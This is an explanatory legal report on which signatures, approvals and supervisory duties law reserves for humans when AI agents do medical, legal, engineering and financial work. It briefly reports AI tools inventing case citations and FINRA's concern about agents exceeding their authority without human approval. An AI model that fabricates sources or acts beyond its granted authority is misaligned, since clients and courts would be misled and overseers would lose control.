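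Doctronic and the state also cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, a share that includes people who cannot afford their drugs. Even by his figures, automated renewal would not address the causes of most of those deaths.

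The American College of Physicians replies that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication. It also argues that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself show that the AI can safely work independently with the full range of patients.

The board describes a doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, while Utah's AI office describes a busy clinician who approves refills from a queue with little individual review. If the office is right, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could be safer than usual care. But the office also concedes that missing medical records matter most in chronic disease, the trial's main target. Five months of agreement rates can't show which system is safer, so researchers would have to compare the health of patients under both.

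### Laws that mention AI

Some states no longer rely on general licensing laws. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, and may use an AI-drafted treatment plan after reviewing and approving it. The therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect clients' emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients. Violators can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

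The ban on therapeutic communication is stricter than a rule requiring approval. A therapist who supervised a chatbot's conversations with clients would still break the law, because the chatbot would be talking to them. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. That leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers general-purpose chatbots, which many people use to talk about their problems but companies don't sell as therapists.

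Rhode Island also passed an express ban in 2026. The Illinois nursing bill that Khan describes would expressly ban AI from performing tasks such as triage. Other laws restrict only the titles used for AI systems. Oregon, for example, forbids the use of the title "nurse" for anything that isn't human. A hospital there could comply by renaming its software, but under a ban on AI triage it would need to have a nurse do the work.

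### Practising law without a licence

US states also reserve the practice of law to licensed lawyers, but their definitions vary, and courts have often had to decide the limits. Software that puts a customer's own answers into a form is usually lawful, but it may not be if it chooses the form or advises the customer on a legal position.

In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit considered a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. Customers typed in their details, and the program worked out which property they could protect from creditors and cited the law that supported the claim. The court held that the seller had practised law without a licence, because the program did more than copy the customers' answers into the right boxes. An AI agent that interviews a tenant and decides which defences to raise does much the same thing.

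Legislatures can quickly change what software may do without a lawyer. In 1999 a federal court in Texas barred the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write their own legal documents. The Texas legislature promptly exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

An agent that works for a lawyer raises fewer licensing problems. It can research the law and draft contracts or letters if the lawyer supervises the work and takes responsibility for it. Court filings also need a signature, which is governed by separate rules.

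England and Wales reserve much less. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including conducting litigation, appearing in court and certain probate work. General legal advice is not one of them, so an agent there may tell a tenant how strong her case is without involving a lawyer. In much of the United States, that could count as unauthorised practice. The agent may not conduct the litigation for her, and a company that wants to automate that step needs authorisation. Garfield AI obtained it in 2025 for a law firm that uses AI to recover small debts, and the regulator required named solicitors to remain accountable for the firm's work.

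## Signatures, seals and certifications

A lawyer's signature on a court filing shows who sent it and makes that lawyer answerable for its contents. Software can prove where a document came from, as banks' servers constantly do for messages that no banker reads. Only attestation, which means vouching for the contents, requires a human, because it needs someone whom a court can fine or a licensing board can strike off.

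EU law has separate names for the two functions. Under the eIDAS Regulation, a company can put an electronic seal on a document to show that it came from the company and that nobody has altered it. An electronic signature belongs to a human being, and the more secure kinds must be under that person's "sole control". An agent could therefore seal ten thousand invoices a night in its company's name. (An American engineer's seal, confusingly, is an attestation.)

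Under US law, whether a signature requires a human to have read the document depends on what the signer asserts by signing. An AI agent's electronic signature can bind a company to an ordinary contract even if nobody has read the terms. But under a regulation reprinted as CustomsMobile's *Signature*, people who sign documents in certain proceedings before the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, certify that they have read them and know what they contain.

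Eight attestations that the law currently requires:

| Document | Who must sign | What the signer asserts | Can someone else sign? | After a false signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US listed company's annual or quarterly report (Sarbanes-Oxley section 302) | Chief executive and finance chief, each | They have reviewed the report, know of nothing misleading in it, and are responsible for the controls behind it | No | Civil action by the securities regulator, including bans from running companies |
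| The same report, if it contains financial statements (section 906) | The same two officers | The report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances | No | Up to $5 million and 20 years in prison if wilful |
| Filing in a US federal civil case (Rule 11) | A lawyer in the case, or a party without a lawyer | After reasonable inquiry, the arguments have a basis in law and the facts have evidence | Staff may submit it with the lawyer's authority, but the lawyer answers for it | Fines, the other side's legal fees, other court orders |
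| Electronic prescription for a controlled drug (21 CFR Part 1311) | The prescriber named on it | The details are right and the pharmacy may dispense | No, though staff may enter the data | Invalid prescription, possible loss of the right to prescribe such drugs |
| Engineering plans (US state law) | The engineer in responsible charge | The engineer did or directly controlled the work | No | Fines, suspension or loss of licence |
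| US aircraft maintenance record | A certificated mechanic or another authorised person | The work was satisfactory and the aircraft may return to service as far as that work goes | Only another authorised person | Suspension or loss of certificate if intentional |
| EU medicine batch record | A Qualified Person | The batch meets the law and its marketing authorisation | Only another Qualified Person | Suspension and national penalties |
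| US tax return prepared for pay | The preparer mainly responsible for its accuracy | The return is true, on all the information the preparer has | No, though software may print the signature | Civil penalties, and up to three years in prison if wilful |

### What the signer must have done first

Paid tax preparers have a fairly light duty to check what clients tell them. They may generally rely on it in good faith, but they must ask questions when it looks wrong or incomplete. If a taxi driver reports $4,000 of income and $60,000 of fuel, the preparer can't enter both figures without asking about them. The duty is the same whether the preparer or an AI agent fills in the form. People who do their own taxes with software don't need a preparer's signature.

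Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) implemented section 302 with a rule it announced in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*. The officers' certification begins by stating that they have reviewed the report. A FindLaw commentary takes this to mean that the officers must read and understand the whole filing and be able to give a basis for believing each statement in it.

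Much of the certification covers only what the officer knows, so an officer can sign an inaccurate report without lying. Weston Smith, a former finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, pleaded guilty to falsely certifying its accounts. But a jury acquitted its former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005, after his lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him.

The controlled-drug rules specify how to sign in much more detail. Under eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, the prescribing software must display the patient's name, the drug, its strength, the quantity and the directions, among other things. The prescriber marks each prescription as ready and then, with those details still on the screen, proves their identity with two of three things: a password, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a separate device called a hard token. Completing that step is the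 signature, and the software can't transmit the prescription without it. The prescriber must also have a legitimate medical purpose, so checking the screen against the patient's file is not enough if the patient should not have the drug.

An aircraft mechanic who approves a job is vouching for physical work, and must generally have done that kind of work before. An uncertificated helper may do the repair, but the supervising mechanic has to watch as much of it as needed to be sure it is right, and be available in person. Even if an agent wrote the whole maintenance record, the mechanic would still have to look at the aircraft.

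Every medicines manufacturer in the EU must have a Qualified Person, often a pharmacist or chemist. No batch can go on sale until one has certified it. Because Qualified Persons cannot do all the checking themselves, under the EU's manufacturing guidelines they may delegate 21 listed tasks, such as confirming that the required tests were done. They may also rely on the company's quality system if they have continuing reason to trust it. An agent could assemble the evidence from a month of production and flag every odd temperature reading, but it could not certify the batch.

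Engineers have the heaviest duty. They must have "responsible charge" of the work they seal, which the model law maintained by US licensing boards defines as "direct control and personal supervision". Sealing finished drawings by someone the engineer never supervised is called plan stamping, and an engineer can lose their licence for it even if the drawings are correct. Some states let an engineer adopt outside work after a thorough enough review. In other states, an engineer who only checks a complete bridge design from an AI agent may not have been in responsible charge.

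In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how the walkways hung from the ceiling, which doubled the load on one set of connections. Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, argued that by custom the fabricator designed the connections, but in 1988 a Missouri appeals court upheld the loss of his licence. An engineer who lets an agent design the connections could likewise be held responsible for them.

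### Lawyers who signed AI-written filings

Courts have most often applied attestation requirements to AI use under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under the rule, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, lawyers certify their filings after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* (1989), the US Supreme Court called the signer's responsibility "personal" and "nondelegable" and held that judges could punish only the individual who signed. The rule has since changed, and a law firm is now normally jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations.

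Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people without lawyers, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October.

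The problem may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 cases of all kinds in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. But the database only includes fabrications that a court noticed, and the remaining errors may be harder to notice. In *United States v. Farris*, one of the appeals that Vaquill lists, the lawyer had used a research tool made for lawyers. Every case he cited was real, but three quotations were invented and he had misstated two of the rulings.

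Several courts have punished people who signed filings they did not write. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's AI platform to draft motions that cited nine cases, eight of them fictitious. Two colleagues signed the motions without reviewing them, according to Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations*. The judge fined the drafter $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each.

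In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a judge in the US District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who signed the filings had violated Rule 11, and set sanctions in proportion to each one's part. One lawyer had drafted with AI and not checked the citations, at least one of which was to an invented case. The lead lawyer had never looked at the filings. The local lawyer had received them on the day they were due and read them in full, but checked no citations.

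Courts are less consistent about local lawyers who sign at the last minute for a firm from another state. A Delaware judge found three lawyers at fault but fined only two, sparing a local lawyer who had received the brief late and took responsibility anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). In June 2026 a Mississippi judge disqualified two local lawyers from a case and fined them $1,000 each for filings they had not reviewed.

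Penalties can be far larger. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court set fines of $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for each of eight invented sets of quotations. With the other side's fees, two lawyers owed $110,204.38. The Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months, largely because they had not been candid. One of them told the court three times that AI "was not used", then said it was possible that it had been.

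These courts mostly relied on duties older than AI, but some have added new ones. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Free software can now check that a case exists, but somebody still has to read it to check that it is cited accurately.

### Two hundred documents and one click

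Suppose an agent prepares 200 documents overnight. In the morning, the person whose name goes on them scrolls down a list and clicks "approve all". The agent then applies that person's stored signature, or logs in to their account and submits everything.

This could break the law because the person may not have done the checks that the signature certifies, or because the law may forbid anyone else to use the signature. Careful reading by that person would fix the first problem but not the second.

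The rules for controlled-drug prescriptions bar doctors both from signing for several patients at once and from letting an agent sign. A doctor may sign several prescriptions together only if they are all for one patient, and only after marking each as ready with its details on display. Two hundred patients therefore need at least 200 signings. The doctor must also keep sole possession of the hard token and may not share the password. Even if the ban on letting "any other person" use these covers only humans, an agent still cannot sign, because the signature consists of the practitioner completing the identity check, and a program is not the practitioner. A doctor who lets an agent sign therefore breaks the rule even after carefully reading every prescription.

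The agent would also break the rules for company reports if it signed the certifications. eCFR's *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* says nobody may sign for an officer under a power of attorney "or other form of confirming authority", and a standing instruction to an agent looks like such an authority. The published report carries only a typed name, but the SEC regulation on CustomsMobile requires each officer to first sign a separate document, by hand or electronically, adopting that typed signature. The company must keep the document for five years. Once the officer has signed it, an agent can insert the name and file the report.

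In states that follow the model rules, an engineer's digital signature must be under the engineer's sole control, so letting an agent hold it breaks the rules. Engineers also can't properly seal any sheet of an agent's design if they first see it when they come to seal it. They can seal many sheets at once if they directed the work. For example, an engineer who has directed a hospital's design for a year can properly seal 200 sheets in an afternoon.

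A mechanic's approval and a Qualified Person's certification are also personal acts, so an agent that performed them under a stored login would probably break both sets of rules. Under US aviation guidance, an electronic signature should be about as hard for someone else to use as a handwritten one. EU guidelines recommend systems that let only a Qualified Person certify a batch. A mechanic who approved 200 repairs with one click would also be signing for work he might never have inspected.

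Courts are more permissive about who submits a filing. Under the national rule on electronic signatures, as described by US Courts, a filing counts as signed if it is made through the lawyer's account with the lawyer's authority and has the lawyer's name in the signature block. Paralegals file this way every day. The US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-7* allows only a filer's "authorized agent" to use the login. Whether software qualifies is unclear, since it is not an agent in the traditional legal sense.

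Even if the 200 filings count as signed, the lawyer has probably violated Rule 11 by not making a reasonable inquiry into them. Reading each for five minutes would take nearly 17 hours. The problem predates AI agents. In 2014 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued a Georgia debt-collection firm, alleging that one of its lawyers had signed more than 130,000 lawsuits in two years, or about 260 every working day. The bureau sued under consumer law, but a lawyer who signs at that pace would also struggle to describe any inquiry under Rule 11.

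Tax return rules come closest to letting an agent sign for a person who has approved its work. Since 2004, the Internal Revenue Service has let paid preparers sign by rubber stamp, mechanical device or computer program, though the preparer remains personally responsible for the signature. An agent can therefore print a preparer's name on 200 returns that the preparer has reviewed. If the preparer instead approves the returns without reading them and one contains an absurd deduction, the preparer faces the penalty. Clients must sign or authorise their own returns separately.

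For most of these documents, the simplest solution is to leave the signing to the person and automate the steps before and after it. The controlled-drug rules even require the software to transmit a prescription as soon as possible after the doctor signs it.

### When the signer cannot see how the agent reached its answer

In a paper on AI agents and Sarbanes-Oxley, Li objects that signatures lose much of their meaning when nobody can reconstruct the agent's work. If an agent's decisions are opaque and vary from one run to the next, a chief executive may be certifying figures whose origin no one can explain, a problem Li calls "epistemic opacity".

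Signers have seldom been able to retrace all the work behind what they sign. The head of a company with 50,000 employees could never follow each entry in the accounts, and nobody can directly observe a junior lawyer's reasoning. Most of these rules concern the result rather than how it was produced. A lawyer doesn't need to know why a chatbot suggested a case, because they can look it up and read it. A doctor can compare the dose on the screen with the patient's record, and a mechanic can test the brakes.

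Li's objection is stronger where the signer vouches for how the work was done. Under section 302, the officers certify that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, and section 404 requires a separate assessment of its controls over financial reporting. If an agent sorts a million payments into "expense" and "investment" without recording why, the finance chief could have staff re-sort a random 500 by hand and run test payments with known categories through the agent. Those checks might give the finance chief a reasonable basis for trusting the totals, even without an explanation for each payment. Similar checks would do less for an engineer, because an independent calculation can show that a beam designed by an agent is strong enough without showing that the engineer controlled its design.

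In some cases no such check is possible, or it takes more work than the agent saves. The signer then has to refuse to sign, since none of these rules excuses a signer for using a tool too complicated to check. The lawyer in *Farris* said he had relied on staff to supervise the AI's output, and the court said this did not meet his obligations. A Qualified Person who can't tell whether an agent misread the sterility results has to hold the batch until someone has reviewed those results.

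## Fiduciary and supervisory duties in finance

A fiduciary answers for decisions made on someone else's behalf. Investment advisers, trustees and company directors owe a duty of loyalty, which means putting the other person's interest first, and a duty of care, which means deciding with reasonable skill and information. An adviser breaches the duty of loyalty by recommending a fund because it pays the adviser a commission, and the duty of care by buying a volatile fund without asking whether the client needs the money next year.

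The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which most US states have adopted, lets trustees delegate investment decisions if they choose the delegate carefully, set the terms and periodically review the results. A trustee who does this need not approve each purchase. People often claim that fiduciary duty requires a human to approve each decision, since software can't be loyal to anyone. Older trust law gives this claim some support, because courts used to forbid trustees to delegate investment decisions, even to experts.

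### Robo-advisers

Robo-advisers, which invest clients' money by algorithm, are the main evidence against the claim. For well over a decade, they have traded without anyone approving each order. Suppose a client with $100,000 fills in an online questionnaire about her age, goals and tolerance for losses, and the software puts 60% in shares and 40% in bonds. If the shares rise by 25% and the bonds don't change, shares make up about 65% of the account. The software then sells $6,000 of them to return to 60%, and no employee has to look at her account.

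The firm behind the software owes the client a fiduciary duty. The Supreme Court has read the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 as imposing this duty on advisers, and the SEC confirmed in a 2019 interpretation that it covers automated ones. A binding SEC rule also lets small advisers that work through a website register with the SEC instead of the states, but only if the site's software generates the advice. If an employee started writing individual advice for clients, the firm could lose that route to registration.

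In 2017 guidance, SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers test their algorithms, ask clients enough questions and explain how far humans are involved. For example, a firm might disclose that its employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account. The guidance isn't binding, but the staff probably didn't consider this arrangement unlawful, since they suggested disclosing it.

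The SEC's enforcement cases also concern firms' conduct rather than missing approvals. In 2022 three Charles Schwab subsidiaries paid $187 million over a robo-adviser that held large amounts of clients' money in cash. The SEC found that Schwab profited by lending out the cash, and had not told clients that, by its own analysis, they would earn less this way in most market conditions. In 2025 two firms in the Two Sigma group, which invests using computer models, paid $90 million in penalties. Their staff had known for years that employees could alter the models without permission, and one employee had done so. The SEC called the failure to fix this a breach of fiduciary duty. Having a human approve each trade would probably not have helped in either case, because the systems were making the trades they were set up to make.

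Registered advisers must put a person in charge of their compliance programme, but that person may never see a particular trade. A binding SEC rule requires them to adopt written compliance policies, review them annually and name an individual to administer them.

An agent built on a language model is harder to supervise than a rebalancing program, because it may treat two identical clients differently. Reasonable care may therefore mean checking far more of its decisions, and in some cases all of them. But the amount of checking would depend on how reliable the agent is, so it could shrink as the agent improved.

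### What SEC officials said in 2026

Investment advisers often vote on clients' behalf at shareholder meetings, and many by default follow the recommendations of specialist firms called proxy advisers. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a speech he gave as the SEC's director of investment management, Brian Daly (2026) asked whether an adviser who routinely does this has made a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives, and answered "Maybe". He recommended AI agents as a cheap way to read hundreds of proxy statements and draft votes, but said that "their output needs to be reviewed" and that AI should enhance human judgement without replacing it.

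That is the closest an SEC official came to the common claim, but Daly did not say that someone must review every vote before the adviser casts it. He accepted that an adviser and client can agree that the adviser will not vote at all, and it would be strange if the duty allowed an adviser to ignore a vote but not to automate it. He was also giving his own views, which do not bind the Commission.

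In a second speech, on 3 February, Daly said that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI in investment management. He pointed out that the industry had already dealt with algorithmic models through disclosure and accepted compliance practices (Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026)). He left open whether a model might have to register as an adviser and how anyone would supervise it (Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026)). He invited firms to propose pilots or ask for no-action relief, in which the staff say they would not recommend enforcement against a particular plan (MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026)). By October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026).

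### Company directors

Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires each director of a corporation to be "a natural person", meaning a human being and not a company. British law requires only that at least one director be a natural person, but an AI system can't fill the other seats because it is not a legal person. The Delaware rule doesn't cover limited liability companies, whose manager can be another company, though somebody still has to form and own that company.

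A Delaware board may adopt an AI system's recommendation. Directors routinely take advice from bankers, lawyers and engineers, and the courts mostly ask whether they informed themselves before deciding. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had no valuation study, and the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. Directors who approved a merger because a chatbot produced a price, without asking how it arrived at that price, would be in a similar position. Many companies have since adopted charter terms that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, so the practical risk is smaller than it was in 1985.

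Directors who rely on advice in good faith also have a statutory defence, but its wording is a poor fit for advice from AI. It covers reliance on the company's own records, on reports from its officers, employees and committees, and on reports from any other "person" whom the company selected with reasonable care and whom the director reasonably believes to be an expert. Software is not a person, so a board would be safer if the finance chief tested the AI's analysis and presented it as their own report.

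Delaware courts have long held that directors cannot vote by proxy, even through another human, so a director can't authorise an AI agent to vote in their place. A director who always votes as the AI recommends casts a valid vote, but risks a claim for failing to exercise any judgement.

Boards can still delegate much of what happens before and after a vote. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that two merging oil companies could have an outside engineering firm settle the value of their reserves, and said that an informed decision to delegate is itself a business judgement. A board could presumably resolve to buy back up to $50 million of the company's shares and leave the timing of each purchase to an AI agent. It could not let the agent choose when to sell the company, because the statute requires the board itself to approve a merger agreement.

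### Pension money

The US Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) limits who may manage pension assets, but it doesn't require the manager to be human. The fiduciary named in a pension plan's documents can appoint an "investment manager", which must be a registered investment adviser, a bank or an insurance company, and must acknowledge in writing that it is a fiduciary. An AI agent is none of these, so it can't be appointed, but a registered adviser that uses one can be. Once a manager is appointed, the plan's trustees are generally not liable for its individual decisions. The plan can sue the manager, and whoever appointed it must keep checking that it is doing its job.

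ERISA does require a human decision in one narrow case. Congress amended it in 2006 so that advisers with a financial interest in the funds they recommend could advise workers on their retirement accounts. One permitted method is to use a computer model that an independent expert has certified as unbiased. The advice must come only from the model, so the adviser's staff may not adjust it, and any resulting trade must take place "solely at the direction of" the worker.

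### What a brokerage has to approve

Brokerages mostly carry out customers' orders, and their duties are more specific than an adviser's. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the SEC oversees, regulates them. Its rules need the SEC's approval and bind its member firms, which can face fines or expulsion. FINRA began a broad review of its rulebook in 2025, so firms should check the current wording. As the rules stood that year, they and the SEC's market access rule required the following:

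| Rule | What it covers | What a person has to do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2210 | Written messages that reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A registered principal approves the message, with some exceptions | Before use |
| FINRA Rule 3260 | Orders that the brokerage places at its own discretion in a customer's account | The firm or someone it designates approves each order in writing | Promptly after the order |
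| FINRA Rule 3110 | The firm's whole securities business | Principals supervise staff and review trades and correspondence, concentrating on the riskiest | Mostly afterwards |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Orders sent to an exchange or similar market | Staff set automatic limits and review them regularly | Limits apply before each order |
| FINRA Rule 1220 | The design of algorithms that trade shares | The people mainly responsible register and pass an examination | Before doing that work |

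A registered principal is a manager who has passed FINRA's examination for supervisors. Under FINRA Rule 2210, an AI agent may write a promotional email about a bond fund for 5,000 customers, but a principal must approve the email before the agent sends it. One approval covers all 5,000 copies.

If the same agent answers 5,000 customers' separate questions, each answer is probably "correspondence", which no one has to approve in advance. Rule 3110 still requires the firm to have a reasonable system for reviewing correspondence, and just opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it. Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025) notes that a chatbot's output may fall into either category, or into a third for institutional investors. An agent that gives 30 people the same prepared paragraph about a fund could therefore need approval for that paragraph,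 even if it sends each copy separately.

Rule 3260 applies to brokers, but it comes closest to what people imagine fiduciary duty requires. The customer must first authorise a "stated individual or individuals" to trade at their discretion, and someone must then approve every order. The approval comes after the order, so it can't stop a bad trade, but approving every order would be a heavy burden if an agent traded hundreds of times a day. Robo-advisers avoid this burden because the registered adviser exercises the discretion and the brokerage only carries out the adviser's orders.

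### Trading that no one could approve in time

Algorithms place orders far too quickly for a person to approve each one, and regulators have not required it. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, instead requires brokerages to use automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like an error. The brokerage must control the limits itself, even when orders come from a customer's computer, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

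The first enforcement case under the rule shows why a human watching a screen would not have been enough. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, had installed new software on its servers but missed one, which still held old code. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and the firm lost over $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed those emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls and procedures, but did not suggest that someone should have approved the trades.

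FINRA's registration rule requires a qualified person at the design stage. It covers whoever is primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, and whoever supervises that work day to day. The rule will be hard to apply if an agent rewrites its own strategy overnight. The sensible reading is probably that the person who set up the agent and lets it make changes is responsible for them, but FINRA wrote the rule in 2016 with human programmers in mind.

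EU rules come closer to requiring a human on the loop. Algorithmic orders go out without anyone's approval, but the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk team must both monitor trading in real time. The monitoring system must raise alerts within five seconds, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

### FINRA's reports on agents

FINRA's annual report on its examiners' findings discussed AI agents for the first time in its 2026 edition, published in December 2025 (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). The relevant section, *GenAI*, lists as risks agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval", agents that exceed their authority, and reasoning that is hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider "where to have 'human in the loop' agent oversight protocols or practices", which leaves each firm to decide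 which steps, if any, need a person.

Law firms have read the report a little more strictly. DLA Piper (2025) takes it to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight "and/or modified quality control testing", so testing alone might still be enough. The section repeats that FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool, so Rule 2210 still requires a principal to approve an agent's promotional email, whatever the report recommends.

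In January 2026 FINRA described the kinds of agent its members were exploring, including some that devise trading strategies and execute the trades. Ruppert states that the blog post describing them, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, creates no new requirements or new interpretations of existing ones.

The 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, its suggested practices include giving agents narrow access to systems, logging their activity in detail and making clear who can shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

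Taken literally, FINRA's suggestion about trading systems would rule out the trade-execution agents it described in January. But a firm that lets an agent trade does not break a rule by ignoring the suggestion. If the agent caused losses, though, examiners could ask whether the firm's supervision was "reasonably designed", as Rule 3110 requires, when it had ignored a safeguard that FINRA recommended.

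### Customers who bring their own agents

FINRA's suggestions concern agents that brokerages use in their own business. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a dedicated account. A customer can tell an agent to buy shares when a price falls, and Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that the agent may place the order without the customer seeing it first. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* adds that the company "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and is not responsible for losses from their decisions.

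Seven House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), questioned this position in a letter to the SEC's chairman dated 23 June. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces any of the brokerage's duties, when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required safeguards such as order limits or trade approvals. They also worried that agents trained on similar data might all sell at once, and urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in 2025. They requested written answers by 31 July, but the letter has no legal force.

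In late September Robinhood went further and offered its own agents, running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that customers can cap how much the agent trades and choose to confirm each transaction, but Finder, a comparison site, says approvals are on by default. Either way, confirmation is a setting the customer controls, and no rule requires it.

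Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not giving advice, and compares the agent's suggestions to those a customer might get from a friend or the internet. The argument is stronger for agents that customers bring themselves. A customer who connects an outside agent is much like one who places orders on the advice of a newsletter, and a brokerage that only carries out a customer's orders has no duty to judge whether they are wise. The argument is weaker when Robinhood selects the models, runs the service and markets it, because the agent then begins to look like Robinhood's employee. FINRA has said since 2011 that it makes no difference whether a person or a computer program initiated a message when deciding whether a brokerage has made a recommendation. The more closely a suggestion fits the individual customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. If it does, the SEC's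 Regulation Best Interest, a binding rule, requires the brokerage to have a reasonable basis for believing that the suggestion is in the customer's best interest.

The two sides disagree about who owes the customer a duty, and the answer would affect whether a human has to approve anything. If the agents belong to the customers, nobody has to approve the agents' orders, though Robinhood's automatic limits under the market access rule still apply. If regulators decided that Robinhood was managing customers' money through the agents, it would probably have to register as an adviser, with a fiduciary duty but no duty to approve each trade. Rule 3260 would require someone to approve every order only if regulators treated the agents' trades as a broker's use of its own discretion, and that would make a service that trades overnight very hard to run.

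## Segregation of duties and dual approval

Companies usually protect their own money by dividing the work of making each payment among several people, which accountants call segregation of duties. Dual approval adds a second approver, as when a bank's website releases a large transfer only after two employees have confirmed it.

Suppose a packaging factory buys an $80,000 conveyor belt. The production manager requests it, the finance director approves the purchase, a clerk sends the money, and a bookkeeper records the payment and compares the books with the bank statement.

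| Jobs kept apart | Fraud this makes harder | Error this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting and approving | The manager orders from his brother's company at twice the price | The factory already has a spare belt |
| Approving and paying | The director approves an invented invoice and sends the money to herself | The clerk notices that the factory has already paid this invoice |
| Paying and recording | The clerk takes $80,000 and records it as repairs | The bank statement shows $80,000 but the books show $8,000 |

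Splitting duties doesn't stop two employees who plan a theft together, and a firm with three employees may struggle to keep four duties separate. An agent could perform all four in a few seconds, but a single mistake could then pass through every step unnoticed, and anyone who gained control of the agent could invent an order, pay for it and hide the fraud.

### What US securities law requires

Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, in the Federal Reserve's *Section 13*, requires companies whose securities are registered with the SEC to have internal accounting controls that give "reasonable assurances" that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". The controls must also restrict access to assets, ensure proper records, and include checks of those records against the company's actual assets at reasonable intervals. The provision does not mention segregation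 of duties or require a human to approve each payment.

A specific authorisation covers one transaction, such as the finance director's approval of the conveyor belt. The Act doesn't define a general authorisation, but the term most naturally means a standing rule for a class of transactions. Management might decide that the factory will pay any invoice under $100,000 from an existing supplier if it matches a purchase order and a delivery record. An agent that pays the $80,000 under this rule is following management's authorisation, even though no manager has seen the invoice.

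Management can't put an untested agent in charge of payments and call that a general authorisation. The Act defines reasonable assurance as a degree that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". That standard depends on how well the controls work, so a reliable agent could meet it better than a careless manager.

The SEC's rule on internal controls, in eCFR's *Controls and procedures*, also leaves room for automation. Spending must follow the authorisations of management and directors, but the controls may provide for either "prevention or timely detection" of unauthorised uses of assets that could materially affect the accounts. A check the morning after a payment can therefore count, as can an approval before it.

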